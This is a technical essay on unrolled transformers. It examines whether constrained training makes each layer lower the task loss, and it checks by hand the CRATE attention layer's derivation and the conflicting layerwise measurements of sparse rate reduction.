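The layers of an ordinary transformer have no stated objective, so the natural quantity to follow is the training loss computed from each layer's output. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, did this for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. They trained it to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. They obtained a prediction at every layer by applying the same readout, a linear map followed by a conversion to probabilities. After ordinary training, the test loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at layer 19.

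The loss at a middle layer depends on the readout as well as on the representations. Ordinary training fits the readout only to the last layer's output. Suppose a middle layer puts all positive reviews at (1, 0) and all negative ones at (−1, 0), but the readout uses only the second coordinate. The readout then gives each class a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69, although the classes are perfectly separated. If the next layer rotates everything by 90 degrees, the loss drops sharply even though the classes are no better separated than before.

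The high loss in RoBERTa's middle layers is thus good evidence that they don't lower the training loss layer by layer, but weak evidence that they make no progress on the task. To test for such progress, one could fit a separate linear classifier to each layer's output on training data and evaluate it on held-out reviews. If these classifiers improved steadily with depth while the shared readout did not, the middle layers would be organising the information in a form that the readout can't use until the last layers convert it.

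### Forcing each layer to lower the loss

If training on the final output doesn't make the layers descend, one can add descent as a requirement. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues require the expected loss at each layer to satisfy

Lₗ ≤ (1 − α) Lₗ₋₁

where Lₗ is the expected loss computed from the output of layer l. Here α is the fraction by which the loss has to fall at each layer, not the Lasso's penalty weight. With α = 0.1 and 24 layers, the last layer's loss could be at most 8% of the starting value.

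A network could satisfy this by making its first layer very bad and improving from there. In the video experiments, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues therefore also require L₁ to be at most (1 − α)f₀, where f₀ is a fixed reference value. The table applies the constraints to four made-up layers with α = 0.1 and f₀ = 0.69.

| Layer | Loss | Highest loss allowed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.621 | −0.021 |
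| 2 | 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.540 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.585 | −0.385 |

The training procedure, called primal-dual, gives each constraint a multiplier μₗ that is never negative. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. Run the network and compute the loss at every layer.
2. Add up the final loss and, for each layer, μₗ times the excess.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this total.
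4. Raise each multiplier in proportion to its layer's excess, or lower it if the excess is negative, stopping at zero.

In the example, the multipliers of layers 2 and 3 would grow, increasing the penalty on those layers until they satisfied their constraints. The multipliers of layers 1 and 4 would fall to zero or stay there. The procedure adds little computation because it reuses outputs the network has already computed.

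The training loss can push the loss at an intermediate layer up as well as down. Lₗ appears in the constraint for layer l and, with the opposite sign, in the one for layer l + 1, so its total weight is μₗ − (1 − α)μₗ₊₁. If μₗ is 1, μₗ₊₁ is 2 and α is 0.1, the weight is −0.8, and training temporarily pushes Lₗ up because a higher Lₗ makes the next layer's task easier. As the excess at layer l grows, μₗ rises and counteracts this. Measuring the trained network can show whether the two pressures settle into a good compromise.

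It may also be impossible to satisfy the constraints exactly. Suppose noise in the text keeps the loss from falling below 0.15 in any network. Starting from f₀ = 0.69 with α = 0.1, the constraints would require a loss of 0.142 by layer 15. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues allow for this by letting training relax the constraints in exchange for a penalty, which amounts to shrinking the multipliers slightly at every update.

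### What the guarantees cover

Under assumptions about the data, the loss and the flexibility of the network, an existing theorem on constrained learning guarantees that each layer's constraint holds to within a margin ζ with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee is approximate and probabilistic because training uses a finite sample, and ζ shrinks as the sample grows.

A guarantee for each layer separately is weaker than one for all the layers together. If failures at different layers were independent, all L constraints would hold with probability (1 − δ)ᴸ. For 24 layers, that is 79% with δ = 0.01 and only 29% with δ = 0.05. Without independence, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − Lδ, which is 76% with δ = 0.01 but negative, and therefore uninformative, with δ = 0.05.

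Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues therefore prove a separate convergence theorem. As the number of layers grows without limit, the lowest expected loss at any layer so far comes within

(1/α) (ζ + Cδν / (1 − δ))

of the best achievable loss. C measures how sharply the loss can change with the network's output. Here ν is not a step size but a measure of how closely the architecture can approximate any desired function. The factor 1/α can make this bound loose. With α = 0.05, a margin ζ of just 0.01 contributes 0.2, which is a lot when guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.69.

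The theorem concerns only the best layer so far, so the loss may rise again in later layers. Hadou and colleagues state this explicitly for their earlier version of the theorem. They compare the trained network to stochastic gradient descent, which keeps returning to the neighbourhood of an optimum but can move away from it in between. The theorem applies at infinite depth, but the networks in the experiments have between 3 and a few dozen layers, so the evidence that they descend has to come from measurement.

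### Results with forced descent

For learned ISTA, Hadou and colleagues required the distance to the Lasso minimiser to fall by at least 5% per layer on average. In the resulting ten-layer network, both this distance and the Lasso objective fell gradually, and the final output was as good as without the requirement. When they removed the requirement from the first layer only, that layer moved away from the minimiser and raised the Lasso objective, while the constrained layers after it descended. They conclude that an unconstrained layer moves in a largely arbitrary direction.

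This is the closest that the forced-descent experiments come to the stated objective, and the choice of constraint mattered. Hadou and colleagues considered requiring the length of the gradient to shrink instead, and Hadou and Ribeiro use that constraint for part of their network. That network took large excursions when trained only on its final output, whereas the constrained version moved mostly steadily towards the solution, with mild oscillations. But a function's gradient can shrink while its value rises. On the function cos x, moving from x = 1 to x = 0 reduces the size of the slope from 0.84 to 0 while the value rises from 0.54 to its maximum of 1.

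For transformers, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues expected forced descent to make networks more robust to noise, because a descent algorithm can keep reducing the loss after a disturbance. The constrained RoBERTa's loss decreased smoothly across its layers. They trained RoBERTa and a smaller model, DistilBERT, with noise of 0.8 times the natural spread of the word vectors, then tested them at noise levels from 0 to 1. On film reviews, the constrained versions of both models were more accurate than the ordinary ones at noise levels above those used in training, and the advantage was larger for RoBERTa. The effects were weaker on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

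Increasing α made RoBERTa's descent more nearly monotone and improved its accuracy under heavy noise, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.3% on data like the training data. The model with higher α also kept its advantage when the noise had a different distribution and when the noise was replaced by random character changes and missing words. Because α changes both descent and robustness, these results are better evidence that the two are connected than a single comparison would be. But a higher α also puts more weight on predictions from intermediate layers, which might improve robustness even without monotone descent. A useful control would be a network trained to predict well at every layer, without requiring each layer to improve on the last.

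The same experiments included the Unrolled Transformer, whose designers derived its layers from an energy function. On text, it performed about the same with and without the descent constraint. So the only network in the comparison derived from an energy function gained the least from the constraint.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of instructions and answers. The constrained version descended more consistently across its layers than the unconstrained one and predicted words more accurately under noise. They then had GPT-5 compare the two versions' answers, adjusting for length. Each version won 50% of the time without noise, but the constrained one won 69.93% of the time with noise at 1.5 times the natural spread. A win under such heavy noise may only mean that one answer is less garbled than the other, so this result is better evidence of robustness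 than of quality.

In video denoising, where the task was to recover clean frames from noisy ones, three architectures and three datasets gave nine cases. At noise levels beyond those in training, the constrained network had lower error in five cases, comparable error in three and slightly higher error in one. If the constraints made no difference and each of the six unequal cases were equally likely to favour either network, five or more would favour the constrained network about 11% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because they share datasets and architectures. The video results alone are therefore only modest evidence that the constraints help.

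Varying the depth gave a clearer contrast in DUST, a video network whose layers follow ISTA-like steps. Adding layers made the constrained version more robust but didn't help the unconstrained one. This would be expected if the added constrained layers were useful.

In all the transformer experiments, however, the constraint applies to the task loss (the cross-entropy or the distance to the clean video), not to the energy or other objective from which the layers were derived. Descent in the task loss can even conflict with descent in a stated objective, as recovery error and the Lasso did in the one-number example. The constrained Unrolled Transformer and DUST may therefore descend on their task losses without descending on their own objectives.

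One could instead put the stated objective into the constraint. This is straightforward for a Lasso with fixed constants. If the objective has learned parameters, both sides of the constraint would have to use the same layer's parameters, as in a step test. If the objective can be negative, as the SRR measure can, the required fall would also have to be an amount instead of a percentage. With α = 0.1 and a previous value of −100, the constraint used above would allow a rise to −90.

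## CRATE: whether the attention step lowers its objective

The constraints in those experiments acted on the training loss. CRATE's image classifiers learn from labels with no constraint on their layers, so any decrease in the stated objective must come from the layers' formula or be a by-product of training. Checking the formula by hand shows a wrong sign in the attention half of each layer.

### The objective and its two halves

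Yu and colleagues start from a picture of what good tokens look like. Every token should lie in one of the K subspaces and follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero within it. Write Yₖ = UₖᵀZ for the tokens' coordinates in the k-th subspace, whose basis Uₖ is orthonormal, and γ for p/(Nε²). The coding rate within the subspaces is then

Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σₖ ½ log det(I + γYₖᵀYₖ)

R is the coding rate of the whole set of tokens, treated as samples from one Gaussian. In the longer version of their paper, Yu and colleagues describe Rᶜ as an upper bound on the tokens' coding rate, which they obtain by projecting the tokens onto the subspaces and adding up the rates. Rᶜ is the sum of ½ log(1 + γs²) over the singular values s of all the Yₖ.

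Sparse rate reduction, R − Rᶜ − λ‖Z‖₀, is high when the tokens spread over many directions overall but only a few within each subspace. Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together leaves R − Rᶜ unchanged. The sparsity term favours rotations that align the subspaces with the coordinate axes, because the tokens then have many zeros.

Each layer splits the work in two. The attention half should lower Rᶜ, and the ISTA half should lower λ‖Z‖₀ − R.

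### Deriving the attention half

The gradient of the first part is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σₖ UₖYₖ(I + γYₖᵀYₖ)⁻¹

Up to scaling, each column of Yₖ(I + γYₖᵀYₖ)⁻¹ is the residual from a regularised regression that predicts one token from the other tokens in the subspace. A gradient step subtracts a little of this residual from each token, which makes the tokens more predictable from each other, so coding them takes fewer bits.

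An exact step would need a matrix inverse for each subspace in every layer. Yu and colleagues reach a cheaper layer through these changes:

1. They replace the inverse with the first two terms of its series, I − γYₖᵀYₖ. The gradient becomes γΣₖUₖYₖ − γ²ΣₖUₖYₖYₖᵀYₖ.
2. They assume that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and that the tokens, all of length 1, lie close to them. Then ΣₖUₖYₖ is about equal to Z.
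3. They replace YₖᵀYₖ, which holds the inner products between tokens, with Aₖ = softmax(YₖᵀYₖ). Softmax turns each column into positive weights that sum to 1, with larger weights for more similar tokens.
4. They drop a factor that shrinks Z, as described below.
5. In the code, they replace the output matrix γ[U₁, …, U_K] with a freely learned matrix W.
6. The code also normalises the input of each half-layer and divides the inner products by the square root of p. It stores the bases in an ordinary weight matrix, with nothing to keep them orthonormal.

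After the third change, a gradient step of size κ reads

Z + ½-step = (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² ΣₖUₖYₖAₖ

where the left side stands for the tokens after the attention half. But the layer that Yu and colleagues go on to define is Z + γΣₖUₖYₖAₖ. The sum is multi-head attention with the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and adding it to Z gives the usual skip connection of a transformer. The longer version of the paper makes the same switch. It justifies W by saying that the free matrix makes training much faster.

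The first and third changes are doubtful even under the derivation's own assumptions. If there are 196 tokens of length 1, with about 33 in each of six subspaces, and γ is 1, the squared singular values in a subspace add up to 33. Unless the 33 tokens are all perpendicular to each other, at least one squared value exceeds 1 and the series for the inverse diverges. So the expansion fails for the tokens that can be compressed. To guarantee convergence for any arrangement of the 33 tokens, γ would have to be below 1/33. With p = 64, ε would then have to be above 3.3, which allows an error more than three times as long as the tokens.

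Softmax is meant to pick out the tokens in the same subspace as a given token. In the most favourable case, the 33 tokens in that subspace are identical and the other 163 are perpendicular to them, so the inner products are 1 and 0. Each token in the group then gets only 2.7 times the weight of each token outside it, and the group gets 35% of the total. Longer tokens would increase this ratio, but the derivation assumes a length of 1.

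### Deriving the ISTA half

The remaining part, λ‖Z‖₀ − R, also has a gradient with a matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoid it as follows, writing Z′ for the tokens after attention:

1. They look for new tokens Z″ with Z′ = DZ″, where D is a learned square matrix called a dictionary. If D's columns are nearly perpendicular and of length 1, then R(Z″) ≈ R(DZ″) = R(Z′), so R drops out of the problem.
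2. They replace the number of non-zero entries with the sum of absolute values.
3. They relax the equation Z′ = DZ″ to a penalty on the misfit, which gives a Lasso problem.
4. They require the entries of Z″ to be non-negative.
5. They take one ISTA step on this problem, starting from Z′ itself.

The result is

Z″ = ReLU(Z′ + ηDᵀ(Z′ − DZ′) − ηλ)

with step size η. This is a genuine proximal gradient step, but on a Lasso with its own learned dictionary. Only the assumption about D's columns links it to R, and training is free to break that assumption.

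By default, η and λ are both 0.1, so the threshold ηλ is 0.01. Normalised tokens have entries of typical size 1, so if D is orthogonal and positive and negative entries are equally common, the threshold sets less than 1% of entries to zero beyond those the ReLU would zero anyway. Most zeros at the start of training would therefore come from the non-negativity requirement.

An appendix gives a more careful derivation, which keeps R and bounds its curvature. Write α for d/(Nε²). If all tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the layer becomes

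Z″ = ReLU((1 + 4/(9(1 + α))) DᵀZ′ − 4λ/(9α))

The first factor stretches the tokens slightly, which raises R, and the subtraction then sparsifies them. This version has no skip connection. It assumes that all tokens are perpendicular, which is hard to reconcile with the attention half because no token would then have similar tokens to average with. Yu and colleagues expect the assumption to hold at initialisation, when the projections are random. They present all these approximations as the simplest possible choices, which others could refine.

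### The sign of the second-order term

Hu and colleagues object to the attention half. They expand Rᶜ in powers of γs², and each singular value contributes

½ log(1 + γs²) ≈ ½γs² − ¼γ²s⁴

The first-order term gives the part of the gradient that shrinks Z, and the second-order term gives the attention part. The second-order term has a minus sign, so a step that lowers it increases s. The implemented layer drops the first-order part and keeps the attention part, so it increases the singular values and raises Rᶜ.

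The effect is easy to see for a single singular value s = 2, with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Step | Change in s | New s | ½ log(1 + s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.805 |
| Exact gradient | −0.1 · s/(1 + s²) | 1.96 | 0.789 |
| First-order term alone | −0.1 · s | 1.8 | 0.722 |
| Both terms of the expansion | −0.1 · (s − s³) | 2.6 | 1.024 |
| Second-order term alone | +0.1 · s³ | 2.8 | 1.090 |
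| Second-order term, sign reversed | −0.1 · s³ | 1.2 | 0.446 |

The table shows two separate errors. Using both terms fails here because γs² is 4, so the expansion replaces the correct factor 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 with 1 − 4 = −3. For s = 0.5, it would give 0.75 instead of 0.8, and the step would be in the right direction. Using only the second-order term is wrong for every value of s, however small.

Hu and colleagues also point out that the expansion is a lower bound on Rᶜ. Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower Rᶜ. The bound peaks at γs² = 1 and then falls without limit, while Rᶜ keeps rising.

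Reversing the sign gives the largest drop in the table because its step is 20 times as long as the exact one. But if s is above about 4.5, the same step overshoots zero by so much that Rᶜ rises.

### The attention-only simulation

Hu and colleagues tested the objection in an untrained stack of 12 attention layers without ISTA steps or normalisation. The input had 196 tokens, each with 384 entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each layer had six subspaces with random orthonormal bases, a step size of 1 and an ε chosen to make γ = 1. They computed Rᶜ before and after each layer using that layer's own bases, so the comparison properly tests the step. Rᶜ rose at every layer and generally increased with depth.

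They then compared five update rules in the same setting. Exact gradient descent lowered Rᶜ across the layers. Descent on the two-term expansion raised it, and so did descent on the second-order term alone, with or without softmax. The fifth rule used only the first-order term. If the six bases are perpendicular to each other, this rule subtracts all of Z at a step size of 1, which destroys the representation and should lower Rᶜ to zero in the first layer.

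The comparison shows that the rise comes from the approximations, not from gradient descent on Rᶜ itself. How far this result applies to CRATE depends on the scale of the tokens. If the Gaussian entries have variance 1, a token's inner product with itself in a 64-dimensional subspace is about 64, while inner products between different tokens are typically about 8 in magnitude. Softmax exponentiates these numbers, so practically all of each token's attention weight falls on itself. Attention then returns a copy of Z, and the layer outputs 2Z.

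In that case, every token doubles in length at the first layer and none changes direction. As in the earlier example of doubling long tokens, this adds about 265 to Rᶜ. The step test correctly shows a rise, but Hu and colleagues' term for it, "decompression", would be misleading because the tokens' arrangement stays the same.

The derivation also requires each token to lie near one of the subspaces, and random Gaussian tokens don't. The simulation is a sound test of whether the formula lowers Rᶜ from an arbitrary starting point, but it gives only weak evidence of what attention does to the tokens of a real image, which are structured and similar to one another.

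### What the shrinking factor would restore

In terms of the regression above, the exact step replaces part of each token with a prediction from the other tokens, and the step with the factor (1 − κγ) does roughly the same. The implemented layer adds the prediction without removing any of the original token, so the token's norm increases.

With γ = 1 and perpendicular subspaces, the factor determines whether Rᶜ can rise or fall if the softmax denominators within each subspace are the same for all tokens. Aₖ is then a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Without the factor, a layer with step size κ multiplies Yₖ by I + κAₖ, whose eigenvalues are all at least 1. No singular value of Yₖ can fall, so Rᶜ can't fall at any step size. With the factor, the layer multiplies Yₖ by (1 − κ)I + κAₖ, whose eigenvalues lie between 1 − κ and 1. No singular value can then rise, so Rᶜ can't rise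 for any κ up to 1.

The factor and softmax therefore restore descent only when used together. Softmax matters because its weights sum to 1, which keeps the prediction about as long as the tokens. Without softmax, the second-order term grows with the cube of s.

The guarantee requires equal denominators. For two tokens on a line, at 3 and 0.5, the short token places 78% of its attention weight on the long one, and a step of 0.1 with the factor moves it to 0.69. The long token barely moves, and Rᶜ rises from 1.164 to 1.175. A γ above 1 can also invalidate the guarantee, because the attention term is weighted by κγ² and the shrinking term only by κγ.

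The derivation of attention as denoising also needs the shrinking factor. Yu and colleagues show that, for a single noisy token, the best estimate of the clean token resembles attention over the subspaces. They match this to the gradient step by setting κ and γ to 1, which makes the shrinking factor zero and so removes the skip connection, but the implemented layer keeps it. With one token, the only softmax weight is 1, so if the token lies in one of the subspaces, the layer with γ = 1 outputs twice the token instead of a denoised version.

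### What normalisation would restore

Layer normalisation gives attention another way to lower Rᶜ. In the pseudocode, the ISTA half normalises its input and has no skip connection. Normalisation therefore removes any growth in the tokens' length during the attention half before the ISTA step, and the rest of the network depends on how the tokens are arranged.

An example with two tokens, (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), separates the effect of growth in token length from the effect of changes in direction. Both tokens have the same length, so their softmax denominators are equal. Each token's attention weight is 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other. The table uses γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Its last column shows Rᶜ computed after rescaling the tokens to their original length.

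| Update | Rᶜ | Rᶜ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.055 | 1.055 |
| Exact gradient | 1.018 | 1.044 |
| Both terms, no softmax | 1.296 | 0.990 |
| Second-order term alone, no softmax | 1.393 | 0.994 |
| Softmax, shrinking factor kept | 1.030 | 1.038 |
| Softmax, shrinking factor dropped | 1.143 | 1.040 |
| Softmax, factor dropped, sign reversed | 0.962 | 1.073 |

The layer with the dropped factor raises Rᶜ without rescaling, as the objection predicts. After rescaling, it lowers Rᶜ slightly more than the exact gradient does. The layer moves the tokens towards each other and lengthens them, and only the lengthening raises Rᶜ.

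The sign-reversed step follows the opposite pattern. It lowers Rᶜ by shortening the tokens, but it also pushes each token away from similar ones. When the tokens are rescaled to their original length, Rᶜ is higher than before the step. In a network with normalisation, reversing the sign could therefore undo the compression it was meant to restore.

For the updates without softmax, the pattern is more general. The second-order term multiplies each singular value s by 1 + κγ²s², which stretches large values more than small ones. After rescaling the whole matrix to its old size, the values are more unequal than before. For a fixed sum of squares, Rᶜ is lower when the singular values are more unequal, so it cannot have risen after rescaling. The step therefore raises Rᶜ by making the matrix larger, while the change in the singular values' relative sizes tends to lower it.

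This defence of CRATE has limits. Layer normalisation fixes the length of a whole token but not the length of its projection onto each subspace, and it has a learned scale and offset. It also can't create compression where attention only copies tokens. With independent random tokens after normalisation, each token still gives about 90% of its attention weight to itself, even when the inner products are divided by 8 (the square root of 64). Image patches should mix more because they resemble each other more than random tokens do, but how much they mix has to be measured.

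The result of a step test can also depend on where Rᶜ is measured. The test may show a rise in Rᶜ directly after the attention half, but a fall when Rᶜ is measured on the normalised tokens that enter the ISTA half.

### The output matrix and the variants of CRATE

The output matrix so far has been the one from the derivation. Hu and colleagues define three variants that differ from CRATE only in this matrix or the sign before it. Let U = [U₁, …, U_K], and let H be the stack of the K head outputs YₖAₖ. With the step size and γ set to 1, the attention halves are as follows.

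| Network | Attention half | Relation to the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Z + WH | free output matrix |
| CRATE-C ("conceptual") | Z + UH | the derived output matrix |
| CRATE-N ("negative") | Z − UH | sign reversed to lower Rᶜ |
| CRATE-T ("transpose") | Z + UᵀH | output matrix transposed |

The objection applies directly only to CRATE-C. In CRATE itself, W has 384 × 384 = 147,456 entries per layer at this width, and training can set them to anything. W could equal U, which would make the layer CRATE-C, or −U, which would make it CRATE-N. The implemented layer's formula therefore doesn't determine whether attention raises or lowers Rᶜ.

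Because CRATE's output matrix W is not tied to the subspaces, its attention step can't be proved always to raise Rᶜ, but the derivation also no longer gives a reason to expect the step to lower it. Before training, W is random, so the update has no systematic alignment with the gradient of Rᶜ. An untrained CRATE therefore can't confirm the derivation of the attention step, whatever its objective curve looks like. An untrained CRATE-C can test the derivation, because its output matrix is still tied to the subspaces.

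CRATE-T is possible because the six 64-dimensional subspaces together have the same width as a token, which makes U square. Its update has the same lack of alignment at random initialisation, because transposing U sends the head outputs to directions unrelated to the subspaces they came from. Hu and colleagues introduced CRATE-T to avoid the extra parameters of W, and they acknowledge that it may no longer optimise the objective directly. They proposed CRATE-N as the more faithful version, which is true if length counts as part of the objective.

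### Compression by the other half of the layer

A whole CRATE layer could lower Rᶜ even if its attention half raises it. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the ReLU in the ISTA half contributes to compression, and a simple calculation supports this. If tokens have independent Gaussian entries, the cosine between two different tokens is about 0. Setting the negative entries to zero halves the tokens' average squared length. It also raises the typical cosine to 1/π, or about 0.32, because the remaining entries are all non-negative. Both changes tend to lower Rᶜ.

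The calculation uses no subspaces, no dictionary and no training, so a fall in Rᶜ over a whole layer may be a side effect of the nonlinearity and would not show that attention compresses. Showing compression by attention requires a step test at the midpoint of the layer, with the tokens rescaled to equal length.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, by CRATE's designers (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), still presents transformers and other deep networks as unrolled algorithms that compress their input step by step. It also derives a causal CRATE for sequences such as text, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The sign problem in the original layer comes from adding the average without shrinking the token first. Causality changes which tokens enter the average, but a causal layer of the same form would need the same test.

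## CRATE measured across layers and training epochs

Two groups have measured CRATE's stated objective at each layer across training epochs, and they describe the effect of training in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues, who designed CRATE, report that the layers of an untrained network are poor at improving the objective and that training makes them much better at it. Hu and colleagues report that untrained networks already improve the objective through most of their depth, and that training worsens the objective's value at nearly every layer.

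### Two terms measured separately on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues trained their networks to classify the photographs in ImageNet-1K into 1,000 classes. CRATE-Tiny, CRATE-Small and CRATE-Base each have 12 layers, and their tokens have 384, 576 and 768 entries respectively. CRATE-Large has 24 layers and tokens of 1,024 entries.

In CRATE-Small, Rᶜ after the attention half of each layer usually fell from one layer to the next, as did the share of non-zero entries after the ISTA half. Both measures were averaged over 1,000 images. The other model sizes behaved similarly. The main exception was the last layer, where the share of non-zero entries rose.

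Yu and colleagues attribute this exception to the linear classifier after the last layer, which has to mix features to predict a class. They suggest that different classes share some of these features. But the classifier uses only the class token, which the network adds to the 196 tokens for the image patches. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on the last layer's outputs for the patches, while the share of non-zero entries depends almost entirely on them. Its rise could be a side effect of weights that training fitted to the class token alone. Counting the class token's non-zero entries separately would test Yu and colleagues' explanation.

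Yu and colleagues also report that models with more layers tend to optimise the objective more effectively. But only CRATE-Large has more than 12 layers, and it also has the widest tokens and the most subspaces, so depth may not be the cause.

The paper compares networks after different numbers of training epochs. The untrained network did not improve the two terms effectively across its layers, and training made the layers much better at it. The model in this comparison is CRATE-Small in the text but CRATE-Base in the caption, and the longer version of the paper has the same mismatch. Both models have 12 layers, so the layer count in the plot doesn't show which is correct. The mismatch hardly affects the qualitative finding, but anyone reproducing the values needs to know which model was used, because Rᶜ depends on the width of the tokens.

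It is also unclear whether the curves come from checkpoints of one run or from separate runs of different lengths. By default, the learning rate declines gradually over 150 epochs, so the weights would still be changing quickly at epoch 50. In a run planned to last 50 epochs, they would have settled by the end.

### The full sum measured on CIFAR

Hu and colleagues trained CRATE and its three variants, CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All four networks had the dimensions of CRATE-Tiny, with 12 layers and six subspaces. They computed the SRR measure, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R with λ = 0.1, for the output of every layer at several epochs.

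In the untrained networks, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose over the last three. As training went on, it increased at every layer of every network, except in the last few layers of CRATE-C. The researchers think the results for the untrained networks partly confirm the design.

The similarity between the four networks supports the conjecture that the ReLU does some of the compressing. If attention caused the fall over the first nine layers, reversing its sign, as CRATE-N does, should change the curve considerably. All four networks show the same overall pattern, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as normalisation or the ISTA half. Hu and colleagues take the similarity as support for sparse rate reduction as a design principle. It seems to be better evidence that we can't tell from this curve whether an attention step compresses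 or does the opposite. The attention updates may also be so small in an untrained network that neither sign makes much difference.

### Differences between the two studies

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Images measured | training and validation | training |
| Networks | CRATE in four sizes | CRATE and three variants, all of Tiny size |
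| Training | Lion optimiser, usually 150 epochs | Adam optimiser, 200 epochs |
| Rᶜ | after the attention half | after the whole layer |
| R | left out | subtracted |
| Sparsity | share of non-zero entries, reported separately | number of non-zero entries times 0.1, added to the sum |
| Finding about training | layers improve the terms more effectively | the sum is higher at nearly every layer |

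The amount of training probably doesn't explain the disagreement. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, so 150 epochs with batches of 2,048 take about 94,000 weight updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so 200 epochs with batches of 128 take about 78,000.

Both groups' networks normalise the tokens before each half-layer, and neither group's formula rescales them again before measuring. It still matters where the tokens are measured, because an attention half adds its update to the tokens it receives, while an ISTA half replaces them. Hu and colleagues measured tokens that had just passed through normalisation and a ReLU. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ on tokens that had then also received an attention update of unrestricted length.

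Part of the contradiction disappears if we read the findings about training as statements about drop and level, since training can increase both. But this can't explain the disagreement about untrained networks, where both groups describe the change from layer to layer.

### How much the number of non-zero entries matters

The formula that Hu and colleagues give contains the plain number of non-zero entries, not their share, so this term may dominate their plots.

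The next table shows how large the coding rates can be. It assumes 196 tokens of 384 entries, each of length √384, as after normalisation without a learned scale. It also assumes six perpendicular 64-dimensional subspaces, with γ set to 1, as in the CIFAR networks.

| Arrangement of the tokens | Rᶜ | R | Rᶜ − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian entries | about 980 | about 730 | about 250 |
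| All tokens identical, spread evenly over the subspaces | 28.3 | 6.5 | 21.8 |
| All tokens perpendicular, each inside one subspace | 583.4 | 758.8 | −175.4 |

The last row shows the kind of arrangement that CRATE is designed to produce. Moving from random tokens to this arrangement improves Rᶜ − R by about 425. Each percentage point of non-zero entries adds about 75 to the measure, so making a further 6% of the entries zero would improve it just as much. If half of all entries are non-zero, their count contributes about 3,760, or 15 times as much as the coding rates of random tokens.

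These figures depend on the number of tokens. CRATE-Tiny uses 196 on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues used the same number in their simulation, but they don't state it for the CIFAR networks. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so patches of 4 by 4 pixels would give 64 tokens. The improvement from random to ideal tokens would then be equivalent to a change of about 19 percentage points in non-zero entries, instead of 6. The number of non-zero entries would still matter, but it would no longer far outweigh the coding rates.

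If the program that produced the plots divided the count by the number of entries, the sparsity term could not exceed 0.1, and the coding rates would determine almost all of the sum. With 196 tokens, the plain count adds more than a thousand to the sum unless fewer than about 13% of the entries are non-zero, so the size of the plotted values would help show which version the program used.

A drop in the number of non-zero entries could also explain why the measure falls across the layers of an untrained network. Suppose the entries entering the first ReLU are Gaussian with mean zero, so half become zero. The next layer subtracts each token's mean before its own ReLU. That mean is positive because no entry is now negative, so subtracting it pushes every zero and many small positive entries below zero. Ignoring attention and the dictionary, the shares of non-zero entries after the first four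 layers would be 50%, 34.5%, 26.4% and 21.5%. With 196 tokens, this would lower the measure by about 1,170, then 610, then 370.

This calculation is idealised, because attention and the dictionary step can both turn zeros back into positive entries. It also doesn't explain why the measure rises after the ninth layer. But it shows that a long decline is possible in a network that has learned nothing, without any compression by attention.

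If the count does dominate, the main result on CIFAR is only that trained networks have more non-zero entries than untrained ones. Training could easily cause this through the learned offset in layer normalisation. Adding 0.1 to every entry before the first ReLU would increase the share of non-zero entries from 50% to 54% and the measure by about 300.

Yu and colleagues plotted the share of non-zero entries for different amounts of training, so the two studies can be compared directly on this measure. Perhaps the trained ImageNet networks also have more non-zero entries than the untrained one, and the improvement is only a steeper fall across layers. If not, training changed sparsity in opposite directions in the two studies, and the cause would have to be the data, the network size or the training method.

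### What leaving out R can hide

Rᶜ and Rᶜ − R can move in opposite directions on the same tokens. In the table of arrangements, identical tokens have by far the lowest Rᶜ, although a network that makes all its tokens identical loses nearly all information about the image. If training moved tokens part of the way from the designers' ideal towards identical tokens, Rᶜ would fall, and the measure of Yu and colleagues would show better compression. Over the full distance, R would fall by about 750 and Rᶜ by only about 555, so Rᶜ − R, the rate part of the SRR measure, would get worse by about 197.

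This is an extreme case, because untrained tokens don't start from the ideal arrangement. But the same reversal occurs whenever training lowers R by more than it lowers Rᶜ, and some evidence suggests that R falls with depth in trained networks. Yu and colleagues drew heat maps of a 50 by 50 sample of the token matrix at each layer of CRATE-Tiny. With depth, the samples became sparser and looked closer to low rank, meaning the tokens lay along fewer directions. Yu and colleagues interpret this as tokens moving closer to the subspaces, but tokens that lie along fewer directions usually also have a lower R.

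Including R doesn't fully prevent collapse either. When tokens go from random to identical, the drop in R cancels only about three quarters of the improvement in Rᶜ, so Rᶜ − R still improves, falling from 250 to 22. A low SRR measure can therefore come from tokens that have become too similar as well as from tokens arranged as intended.

### The length of the basis vectors

Training can change the length of the basis vectors because nothing keeps the learned bases orthonormal. Yu and colleagues rescaled these vectors to a common length before checking how much the learned subspaces overlap. They found the subspaces nearly perpendicular, especially in the deeper layers. Their formula for Rᶜ does not rescale the vectors.

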